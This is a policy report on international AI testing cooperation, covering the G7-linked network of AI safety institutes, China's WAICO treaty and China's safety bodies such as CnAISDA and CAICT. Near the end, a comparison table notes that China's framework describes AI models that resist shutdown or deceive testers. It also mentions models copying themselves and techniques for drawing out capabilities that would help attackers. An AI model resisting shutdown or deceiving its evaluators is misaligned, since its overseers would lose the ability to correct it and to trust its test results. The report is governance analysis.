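An evaluator following the guidance first defines the ability to be measured, then looks for existing tests that measure it and are hard enough that leading models don't all score near the top. The evaluator then adjusts prompts and settings so that the model shows what it can do, a step called elicitation. Evaluators often make the mistake of tuning their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score, like a student practising on the exam paper. NAAIMES suggests setting aside two to five questions for experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for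 tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result.

The guidance also reflects problems the institutes met in their own exercises. It recommends that evaluators check automated marking against human marking, start with small runs to catch bugs, and keep full logs as well as scores.

The guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, studies of how much a model helps people carry out tasks, or how to interpret results. G7 ministers worried in October about misuse and loss of control, and much of the evidence on those two dangers would have to come from the kinds of test that the guidance omits.

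UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that three institutes published separately on questions left open in February. Singapore's paper covers testing a whole AI system, such as a chatbot with its tools and filters, rather than only the underlying model. Canada's argues for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard. France's advises evaluators with limited resources to ask first which decision their results could change.

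### Who can test a model before release

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model after its release, but to test a model before release, an institute needs the developer to give it access. The members differ widely in their ability to get that access.

The UK institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to evaluate their models. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many other countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work, presumably partly because they can't easily run such tests themselves.

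CAISI has agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements cover evaluation before release, so CAISI should have been the natural place for Washington to examine new models.

A month later, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate route for developers to voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and gives NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consultative role. It does not mention testing directly and rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the new route would connect to CAISI's evaluations or run alongside them.

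This also matters to the other nine members, because a civilian standards centre can discuss its methods with Kenya or Singapore more freely than an intelligence agency can. If the most important early testing moves to the security agencies, CAISI may have less to contribute to the network.

The network does not give its members access to AI models, and a member can compel a test only under its own law. Where an institute relies on a voluntary agreement, the company decides whether to give it access. The institute can report a dangerous result, but the agreement alone does not let it stop the model's release.

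Shared methods can still affect companies indirectly. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and the network's guidance could help evaluators meet that standard.

### Unequal partners

The joint exercises were meant partly to pool capacity, but the institutes did unequal shares of the work. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each institute did. Singapore and the UK helped lead all three exercises and ran models in each. Australia ran models in two, and Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs.

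Kenya's case is more striking because its contribution grew. In the February 2025 exercise, its staff marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili. In the agents exercise, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking guides. Automated marking was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the Kenyans were well placed to spot faults in a marking system they did not control. Kenya is also missing from Australia's list of attendees at the July 2025 Vancouver meeting, where the network published the agents exercise.

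Canada is a rich country in much the same position, so money is not the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues also caution that the reports may leave out work by participants who were not leading, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. They propose giving every participant direct access to the models and at least one part of the exercise to lead. The leading institutes would lose some control and probably work more slowly, but more countries could check a result for themselves.

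### Does technical work outlast declarations?

The United States has kept working with the other institutes, even though it took no part in the 2025 agents exercise and the network could easily have lost its founding chair. American officials attended the Vancouver meeting, and the other institutes used a version of Cybench from CAISI, the American institute, for their hacking challenges. Five months later CAISI hosted the San Diego talks. The 2026 guidance draws heavily on a NIST draft and refers evaluators to a joint British and American paper on analysing test logs.

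The Hiroshima AI Process has fared worse at the political level, where G7 leaders left it out of the texts they published in Évian. Technical work has some advantages, since testing software works the same way after an election and two governments can use it without agreeing on regulation. Specialists can also continue their work under a new name, while a leaders' declaration depends on leaders still being willing to repeat it.

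The network has survived only one change of administration, though, and it did so by narrowing its work. Members kept the work nobody objected to and did less on judging risk, which is the most useful part for a government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The joint exercises, which take far more staff time than a guidance document, appear to have stopped after July 2025. According to UK AISI, members plan to work next on good practice for testing agents. Agreement will be harder to reach there because much less of the science is settled.

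## What has China set up, and what does its new organisation commit members to?

Chinese officials have focused mostly on who gets to use AI and who has a say in how it develops, and less on testing models. Since 2023 they have promoted their position through a list of principles, a campaign at the United Nations, an action plan and finally a treaty, which 38 countries had signed by November 2026. Published accounts of the treaty describe an organisation with broad aims and hardly any duties for its members. They do not cover how members vote or who funds it, so it is hard to tell how far China will control it.

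### From principles to a treaty

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of positions, in October 2023, the year the G7 began its Hiroshima process. In it, China wanted developing countries to have a larger voice, objected to groups of countries shutting others out of the technology, and supported talks within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China, traces the new organisation to two of the initiative's principles. One is respect for national sovereignty in how countries use AI, and the other is that AI should develop as a global public good under the UN.

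In 2024 China worked mainly through the UN. In July the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity, meaning the skills, computing power, data and institutions a country needs to use AI. The resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and passed without a vote, but such resolutions are not binding. China followed it in September with its own AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All.

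Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), on 26 July 2025 at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. The conference drew participants from 73 countries and regions, according to Fudan University. China also released its Global AI Governance Action Plan there. The plan covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety testing, and is not binding. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* cites Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, as saying at the time that WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

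Xi promoted the idea in person on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, the first time he had formally raised it at a multilateral leaders' summit. He presented the organisation as a way to provide public goods through cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Of APEC's 21 members, only China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei are known to have signed. The United States, Japan and Canada, which are also APEC members, have not joined.

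Preparations sped up after China and Zambia jointly promoted AI capacity building at UN headquarters in New York, according to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet. But TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced it would join until the day of the signing.

### Who has signed

Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Pakistan and Laos sent their foreign ministers and Kazakhstan sent its minister for AI, while Russia sent a deputy head of the presidential office, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

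Eight more countries signed two weeks later. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, and the other six used diplomats already posted to China, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records. SESEC lists the resulting 37, arranged here by region:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
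| North, West and Central Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Senegal | Sudan, Togo |
| East and southern Africa | Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, South Africa, Zambia | Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the total had risen to 38, according to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua, reports the figure but does not name the newest member.

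The 37 named members include no G7 country and no EU member state. India is also missing, although Brazil, Russia and South Africa, its early partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies, all signed. Thailand is missing too, though its prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the signing. The membership does extend beyond China's closest friends. Serbia and Vietnam also belong to the Hiroshima Friends Group, and Kenya to the institute network.

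A Chinese science exchange centre, cited by SESEC, estimates that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's land and people. More than a third of those people live in China, so the population is spread unevenly across the members. SESEC adds that most members have limited technological capabilities.

### What the agreement contains

SESEC summarises some of the agreement's terms and lists a copy on Digital Watch, a website that tracks digital policy. The Chinese foreign ministry, Xinhua and the RCC, a group of communications authorities in post-Soviet countries, have also published summaries. The list of functions in the RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) is the most specific about technical work. The fullest Chinese account is *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report that relies on unnamed sources.

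| Subject | What the summaries report | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | An independent intergovernmental organisation with headquarters in Shanghai | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Aims | International cooperation and governance that keep AI beneficial, safe and fair | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| Functions | Harmonising technical standards, making systems work together, supporting open-source development | RCC |
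| Membership | Open to any state | SESEC |
| Observers | The Council may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations | SESEC |
| Council | Takes decisions; may create working groups and subsidiary bodies | SESEC |
| Secretariat | Carries out the Council's decisions | SESEC |
| Voting | The agreement sets decision-making procedures, which the summaries do not describe | 孙 and 周 |
| Funding | Not covered | |
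| Entry into force | Not covered | |
| Duties of members | No specific duty mentioned | |

The summaries also leave unclear whether every member sits on the Council. If only some do, how members choose them would matter as much as the voting rule.

The sources quoted by 孙 and 周 called the organisation a platform for international exchange and cooperation. They said joining it does not affect a country's dealings with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. These assurances would matter to Kazakhstan, which also belongs to the American-led Pax Silica group. However, they come from a description given to a state news agency, and the word "unnecessary" could allow constraints that somebody later considers necessary.

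The other reported details support the reassurance, though. None of the listed functions requires a government to regulate its companies, test a model or report an accident. The G7's arrangements don't bind governments either, but its code at least contains eleven requests to developers, and their answers to its questionnaire are published. WAICO has no published equivalent.

Its plans have also moved away from the guidelines that Ma described in 2025. 孙 and 周 list three priorities for its work:

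1. Building capacity in developing countries through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research.
2. Matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects. This includes promoting "AI+", China's term for applying AI throughout the economy.
3. Supporting the UN, its development goals and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy.

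The second priority includes building policy consensus and sharing good practice, so written guidelines could still follow. Harmonising standards is also still on the RCC's list of functions. But the early work looks more like that of a development programme than a regulator.

It is also unclear how large a part safety will play in WAICO's work. SESEC's summary of the organisation's aims includes reducing risks and promoting safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI, but none of the three priorities mentions testing frontier models or responding when one fails. CnAISDA, the Chinese body that deals with foreign AI institutes, is separate from WAICO.

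### Signed, but not yet running

Countries that have signed the agreement are not necessarily bound by it yet. Under ordinary treaty law, a state that signs subject to ratification should avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It takes on its other obligations only after it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. China calls all 38 countries founding members, but that term describes their political position more clearly than their legal one.

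China ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. The decision by 全国人民代表大会常务委员会 (2026), the standing committee of the national legislature, is a single sentence approving it. Guo said three days later that China was the first to ratify. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary by the state newspaper 经济日报, presented ratification less than four months after signature as proof of China's commitment.

It also means that no other signatory had ratified before China. Treaties of this kind commonly enter into force once a set number of countries have ratified them. WAICO could legally exist within months if it needs only a handful of ratifications, but if it needs half of its founders to ratify, it will have to wait for many governments and parliaments with more urgent business.

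Guo also said China would keep working to turn the organisation into a functioning body, so it was not yet one. SESEC described its leadership and governance as still unsettled after the summer signings. China does not appear to have announced a secretary-general or a first Council meeting by early December. The president of Kazakhstan, a member, has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

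Chinese state media treated the founding as more complete, with Xinhua publishing *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) the day after the ceremony. The claim that WAICO is the first is debatable, because the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative of governments with ties to the OECD, dates from 2020. SESEC describes WAICO as the partnership's counterpart for developing countries. Unlike the partnership, though, WAICO has a founding treaty.

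### 5,000 training places

China itself has made the most concrete promises so far. In a speech to the Shanghai conference on 17 July, Xi pledged developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to another Xinhua report, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026).

That is 1,000 places a year. If China divided all of them equally among the other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year. This could make a noticeable difference to a small ministry, but it would do little for a country the size of Indonesia, which needs to train teachers and engineers as well as officials. The pledge also counts seminars, and the report does not give their length, so a place might mean a few days in a classroom or several months of technical study.

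Xi also said China would develop centres for applying AI with six regional and political groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. It would also give 30 countries access to MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI. Governments can use training and storm warnings without owning a large data centre.

In Li's report, none of the three offers depends on joining WAICO. The partner groups include many countries that have not signed the agreement, including most African Union members. A government could therefore accept Chinese help without joining, or join and still receive the help through a ministry in Beijing rather than the new secretariat.

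### China's case: a voice and access

Chinese officials make two complaints on behalf of developing countries. The first is that these countries have too little say in AI governance. 经济日报 calls their representation seriously inadequate, and considers the present arrangements fragmented and slow to keep up with the technology.

The G7 track's membership partly supports this complaint. Six of the G7's seven countries are in Europe or North America, and the institute network has one African member. The Friends Group is larger than WAICO, but governments join it to support a code that the G7 has already written. WAICO's signatories will at least belong to the organisation that makes the decisions, though their influence will depend on the Council's rules.

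The second complaint is about access to the technology. In Shanghai, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States in the passage 李 reports, but the wording fits China's long-standing objections to American export controls. The US government's June ban on foreign use of two Anthropic models had made the complaint harder to dismiss, even among America's allies.

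Members have made similar requests. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for developing countries to have broader access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global. Chinese state media present WAICO as an answer to demands from the "Global South". Remarks like Hun Manet's suggest that the demand exists, but they do not show that a new organisation is the best way to meet it. China could train officials and share weather software without a treaty, and had already promised to help with capacity building through the UN.

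António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, supported the argument about representation. He attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". According to Xinhua, he also called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

The remark about a handful of countries is awkward for the G7, but it also sets a standard that is hard for WAICO to meet, because more than 150 UN member states have not signed its agreement. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to all of them.

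### The critics' case: influence outside the UN

Critics see WAICO as a way for China to build its own influence. In 2023 China supported talks on an AI institution within the UN framework. Three years later it founded one outside the UN system, as Caixin Global points out, with headquarters in China. SESEC considers WAICO the product of years of Chinese efforts to build an alternative to existing rules, and compares its pattern with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. An Asian diplomat, quoted by TNW from Reuters, was more guarded, saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" left behind in the AI race.

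The new organisation is outside the UN, but so are the OECD, the G7 and the institute network, and few of China's critics object to them on those grounds. It matters more whether the other members could stop China from doing something they disliked, which depends largely on votes and money.

If each member has one vote in the Council and a majority decides, the others could outvote China. If decisions require consensus, Lesotho could block a Chinese proposal, but China could also block anyone else's. If votes depend on members' financial contributions, as they largely do through shareholdings in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China would probably have the most votes in WAICO. 孙 and 周 report that the members will follow the principle of "sovereign equality", which fits equal votes or consensus better than weighted votes but does not specify a voting rule.

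Funding could give China more influence even if every member has an equal vote. Fixed dues from all members would give the secretariat an income that the host could not easily withdraw. If the organisation relied on voluntary contributions instead, it would have to keep its donors content, and China is the most likely large donor among these members. Who pays the staff, and whether they come from many countries or are mostly on loan from Chinese ministries, will affect the daily work more than any statement of aims.

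China might not need to win votes in WAICO for its standards to spread among members. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to members adopting Chinese-led standards in practice. A country with few specialists could adopt a Chinese standard because its officials had trained on Chinese systems and its suppliers already used the standard. This would not require a Council decision, so even a fair voting rule would not prevent it.

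This worry is reasonable, but it is still a prediction, because the organisation has not yet published a standard. Membership would not stop a country from working with the G7 or the UN, and Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are large enough to bargain. A country that gains trained staff may also become better at judging Chinese offers, including when to refuse them.

Guterres's presence makes it harder to call WAICO a rival to the UN, but it was not a judgement on WAICO's rules, which had yet to be put into practice. According to an AI-generated summary on Caixin Global's website, the speech combined praise with a warning that AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries and destabilise global security. Guterres also said that the UN would soon propose a fund for AI development, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had already joined a UN network for building capacity.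 If China puts money and training places into those UN schemes as well as its own, WAICO's third priority will look more credible.

Guterres also asked for mutually recognised governance standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability for harm, which training courses cannot supply. WAICO could develop these standards under its mandate to harmonise technical standards, but its members would first need specialists able to test advanced models, and most of China's are in institutions outside the organisation.

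## Does China have an AI safety institute that could work with the others?

China's specialists in testing advanced AI work in several universities, laboratories and state research bodies. Eight of these institutions form the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to other countries' AI institutes. The association does not test models itself, so a foreign institute can talk to it but would have to work with one of its members to run a joint test, as Singapore has done.

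### A coalition for meetings abroad

CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. Its members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two research bodies under the industry ministry. One, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), tests AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, mostly supports industry and has little connection to AI.

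Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, conclude from dozens of interviews that the association's main purpose is to represent China in international talks. It also advises the government. In 2024 several Chinese groups seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared for a supposed national one. With a coalition, the government did not have to pick a winner, create a new agency or place new limits on Chinese developers. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations.

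The association had no named director when it launched, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its most prominent figures all work at Tsinghua, which also provides its address and phone number. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has done most of the public speaking. Xue Lan, a policy scholar, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, is among the country's bluntest speakers on AI risk. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

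The government's role is less clear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which ministry had provided it, though they suspected the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. The same researchers report in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that an official from the commission has since publicly confirmed the government's backing. But nothing published shows that CnAISDA can make commitments on the government's behalf.

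The organization's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order and calls it a research network. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

### How it compares with the British and American institutes

| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
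|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Coalition of eight existing institutions | New government body | Centre within the standards agency NIST |
| Main work | Representing China abroad, advising the government | Testing, research, international work | Testing, guidelines, voluntary standards |
| Staff and budget in 2025 | None of its own | Over 100 staff, about £50 million a year | Not given by Singer and colleagues |
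| Testing | Left to its members | Does its own | Does its own |
| Access to unreleased models | No agreement reported | Agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others | Agreements with five developers |

Access to models before release may be the most important difference. If British testers find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, they can tell the developer in time to fix it. CnAISDA would depend on a member to find the problem and on a developer or ministry to act on it.

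The association was still active in mid-2026, with the same eight members. On 18 July, two days after the first countries signed the WAICO agreement, it held a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on evaluation, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people attended, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long-running tasks, and "cognitive erosion". A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for AI safety capability.

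The organisers said CnAISDA would keep advancing research on evaluating frontier AI, which goes beyond the diplomatic role that Singer and colleagues described a year earlier. But they announced no joint test or formal agreement, and members' own staff gave the talks that the organisers reported. CnAISDA may become a place where Chinese testers coordinate their work, but so far it looks more like a convenor.

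### Who tests models in China

The Chinese work that most resembles that of the British and American institutes comes from the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a detailed process for monitoring and managing the risks of frontier models, and assessed a range of Chinese and foreign models against it. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, evaluation software made by the UK institute.

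Earlier Chinese testing had paid little attention to dangers such as models that deceive their users or help spread chemical and biological weapons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had moved closer to practice in Britain and the United States. But AI Frontiers rates risk evaluation in China as far less developed than in either country.

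CAICT tests more routinely. It launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance. In July 2025 it published ratings of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handled coding tasks. It rated two models high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results.

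CAICT leaves the model's name out of most of the results it reports, which limits what outsiders can learn from this. For example, it said that harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model rose by 200 per cent when testers tried to provoke it, but it did not name the model, so a foreign institute could not repeat the test and a customer would not know which product to avoid.

Chinese testers also use "safety" for a wider range of problems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Some tests look for content that the government considers harmful to China's image, while others check whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. When CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model, they found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories" and called this a new kind of content security risk. British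 testers might not count the same behaviour as a safety failure, so they can learn little from a Chinese safety score without a list of what it measures.

### CAICT's invitation in Geneva

In July 2026 CAICT launched an International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems at AI for Good, a summit in Geneva run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU. (A foundation model is a general model that developers adapt for many uses.) CAICT called on organisations worldwide to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues, who do not name any organisation that joined.

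CAICT may have presented the plan at a workshop on 8 July about evaluating foundation models. According to Future Ethics' *UN AI for Good 2026* (2026), the agenda included jointly developing evaluation systems and "international initiatives", and the organisers called the workshop an "open, exploratory discussion". Until CAICT names partners or publishes shared tests, the initiative is little more than an open invitation.

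It also faced competition at home later that month, when a group that included Huawei, Baidu and a Chinese standards institute released an international version of QiuSuo, a set of benchmarks for language models, agents, robots and computing power. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* reports that QiuSuo's backers want other countries to recognise the results. A foreign institute interested in working with China now has at least two sets of tests to consider, neither from CnAISDA.

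### The record of contact

A vice minister of science and technology led China's delegation to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes. China signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". Chinese representatives also attended the Seoul summit in May 2024, but China was not among the governments that agreed there to build a network of institutes.

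When that network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, individual Chinese experts joined some of the sessions. China itself was not a member. DigiChina heard three explanations from observers:

- China had been too slow to create an institute.
- The organisers wanted only like-minded partners.
- Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not getting an invitation.

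DigiChina could not tell which explanation was right. The first became weaker once CnAISDA existed, but the UK AI Security Institute still listed no Chinese member when the network met in July 2026. Neither DigiChina nor Singer and colleagues mention an invitation to CnAISDA, an application from it or a refusal by either side. Their accounts end in February and June 2025, and officials may have made private approaches before or since.

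The network has run its tests without China. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists no Chinese participant in the February 2025 test of safeguards across languages, although Cantonese was one of the languages. A Chinese institute could have contributed native speakers and local knowledge without seeing anything secret.

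Individual members have gone further than the network. The UK institute has contacted Chinese organisations, though Singer and colleagues do not report the result. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Outside government, BAAI agreed with the Eclipse Foundation, a European software group, in March 2026 to develop an open-source evaluation project for European needs, according to APP's *China, Eclipse Foundation sign AI evaluation deal aimed at Europe*.

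CnAISDA's July 2026 meeting drew members of conference delegations from the UK, the US, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the network. Visitors from the Netherlands and India and science officials from foreign embassies also came. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University does not say whether any of these visitors worked for an AI institute. The meeting shows that foreigners will discuss testing with CnAISDA, but not that the other institutes will work with it.

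### What stands in the way

The British and American institutes have no obvious Chinese counterpart. CnAISDA has the diplomatic role, its members have the laboratories, and several ministries share responsibility for regulation. If a foreign institute found a serious flaw in a Chinese model, it could tell CnAISDA, but it wouldn't know whether the warning would reach someone able to act. The Chinese government could fix this without creating a new agency by giving CnAISDA, or one of its members, a published mandate to receive such warnings.

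The content of the tests is a harder problem. To test whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, evaluators need questions about the difficult steps and an answer key. They also need techniques for drawing out the model's full capabilities, and those techniques would be just as useful to an attacker. A government that shares its results may reveal weaknesses in its own companies' models. American policymakers also worry that technical cooperation could improve Chinese AI with both military and civilian uses.

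US law and politics add to the difficulty. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts how organisations under US jurisdiction can trade with it or transfer technology to it. The listing does not forbid non-commercial contact but is likely to discourage it, according to AI Frontiers, because the boundaries are unclear in a technical subject like AI. American lawmakers have also proposed restrictions on AI research with China. Other members of the network have more freedom, as Singapore's work with BAAI suggests, but they would probably struggle to bring in a Chinese body over American objections. CAISI lists resisting "authoritarian influence" among its reasons for taking part in the network.

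Chinese officials distrust small groups that set rules for everyone else. At its launch, CnAISDA proposed that the UN be the central platform for consultations on governance and that AI institutes help organise dialogue and share good practice. A ten-member network that formed without China fits poorly with that proposal.

This objection is probably easier to overcome than the others. Singer and colleagues see the creation of CnAISDA as a sign that China will discuss frontier AI outside the UN. Li Yan, who studies technology and security at a Chinese think tank, makes a similar case in a journal from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University. Li recommends using "small cooperation" to drive "large mechanisms", starting where countries have most in common. Chinese specialists who share this view could accept a small technical project if it did not look like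 a club for containing China.

### What testers could share

Much testing work is not secret. Yao told the Shanghai meeting that trust in AI safety depends on open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations. The network's public guidance covers many of the same points.

Procedures are the easiest thing to share, and the ITU has already published a general one for testing foundation models. It covers the steps from analysing requirements and preparing data to running the tests and interpreting the results, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. The ITU's *H.FDM-AC-GEN* (2023) shows that Chinese organisations, including China Mobile and the industry ministry, proposed it.

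Chinese and foreign institutes can also share software, as the Shanghai laboratory's use of Inspect showed, and tasks on harmless subjects, like the maths and reading questions in the network's pilot. They could repeat that pilot with an open-weight model. They could also compare human and automated marking in Chinese and English.

Evaluators would need to hold back working cyberattacks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and detailed questions and answers about weapons. They might still exchange summaries, such as whether a model had crossed an agreed danger threshold and how confident the testers were. The other side could not check the questions, so it would have to trust the summaries. A record of matching results on harmless tests would give it some reason to trust them.

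However, the material that is easiest to share is the least informative about catastrophic risk. Two laboratories can agree on a model's maths score without learning whether the model would help someone make a bioweapon. Singer and colleagues trust the informal spread of ideas between countries more than rigid international frameworks. The Shanghai laboratory's work supports their view, since it adopted British software without any known agreement between the two governments. But using another country's software does not oblige anyone to share warnings, which a government facing a dangerous model would need more than the software.

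## Could safety tests and standards from one track count in the other?

Safety tests and standards from one track could count in the other for some purposes. A company can already show customers in Shanghai and Paris the same certificate for how it manages AI, and specialists on both sides describe many technical dangers in much the same way. But no G7 government appears to have agreed to accept a Chinese safety test of an AI model in place of its own, and China does not appear to have accepted a foreign one. Better testing methods would solve only part of the problem, because the two sides' rules have partly different aims.

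### The rules side by side

G7 members share the voluntary Hiroshima code and its questionnaire. China has a broad, voluntary guide to AI risks and binding rules on narrower subjects.

The guide comes from National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), a standards body under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 drafted the latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with research institutes and companies and released it on 14 September, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at a Beijing university, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the previous version, describes the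 annual updates as the regulator's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding law.

Guidance can quickly lead to formal standards in China. Sheehan and Singer (2025) note in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after its first framework, and that some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force nine months after that. In July 2026, the national standards administration approved work on a mandatory standard for the security of AI agents, according to the industry newsletter 网信产业动态周报. The same week, the state planning agency promised to speed up a general AI law.

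China's main binding rules so far are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, and the labelling rules of September 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, adds basic safety requirements for generative AI services. It is a recommended standard (GB/T 45654), but regulators can draw on it when they assess a service.

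The Hiroshima column below combines the code, questions from the original questionnaire (OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*), and the changes in version 2.0.

| Subject | Hiroshima code and questionnaire | China's Framework 3.0 | China's binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers should assess models that copy themselves or train other models; version 2.0 also covers AI agents | AI must stay under human control; describes models that resist shutdown or deceive testers | No specific duty in the 2023 measures |
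| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | Developers should assess both | Covers cheaper and more automated cyberattacks; version 2.0 also covered terrorists' access to knowledge about weapons | General bans on content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism |
| Testing before release | Internal and independent testing; companies describe how they decide a model is fit to leave development | Company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators | Security assessment and registration of algorithms for services able to sway public opinion |
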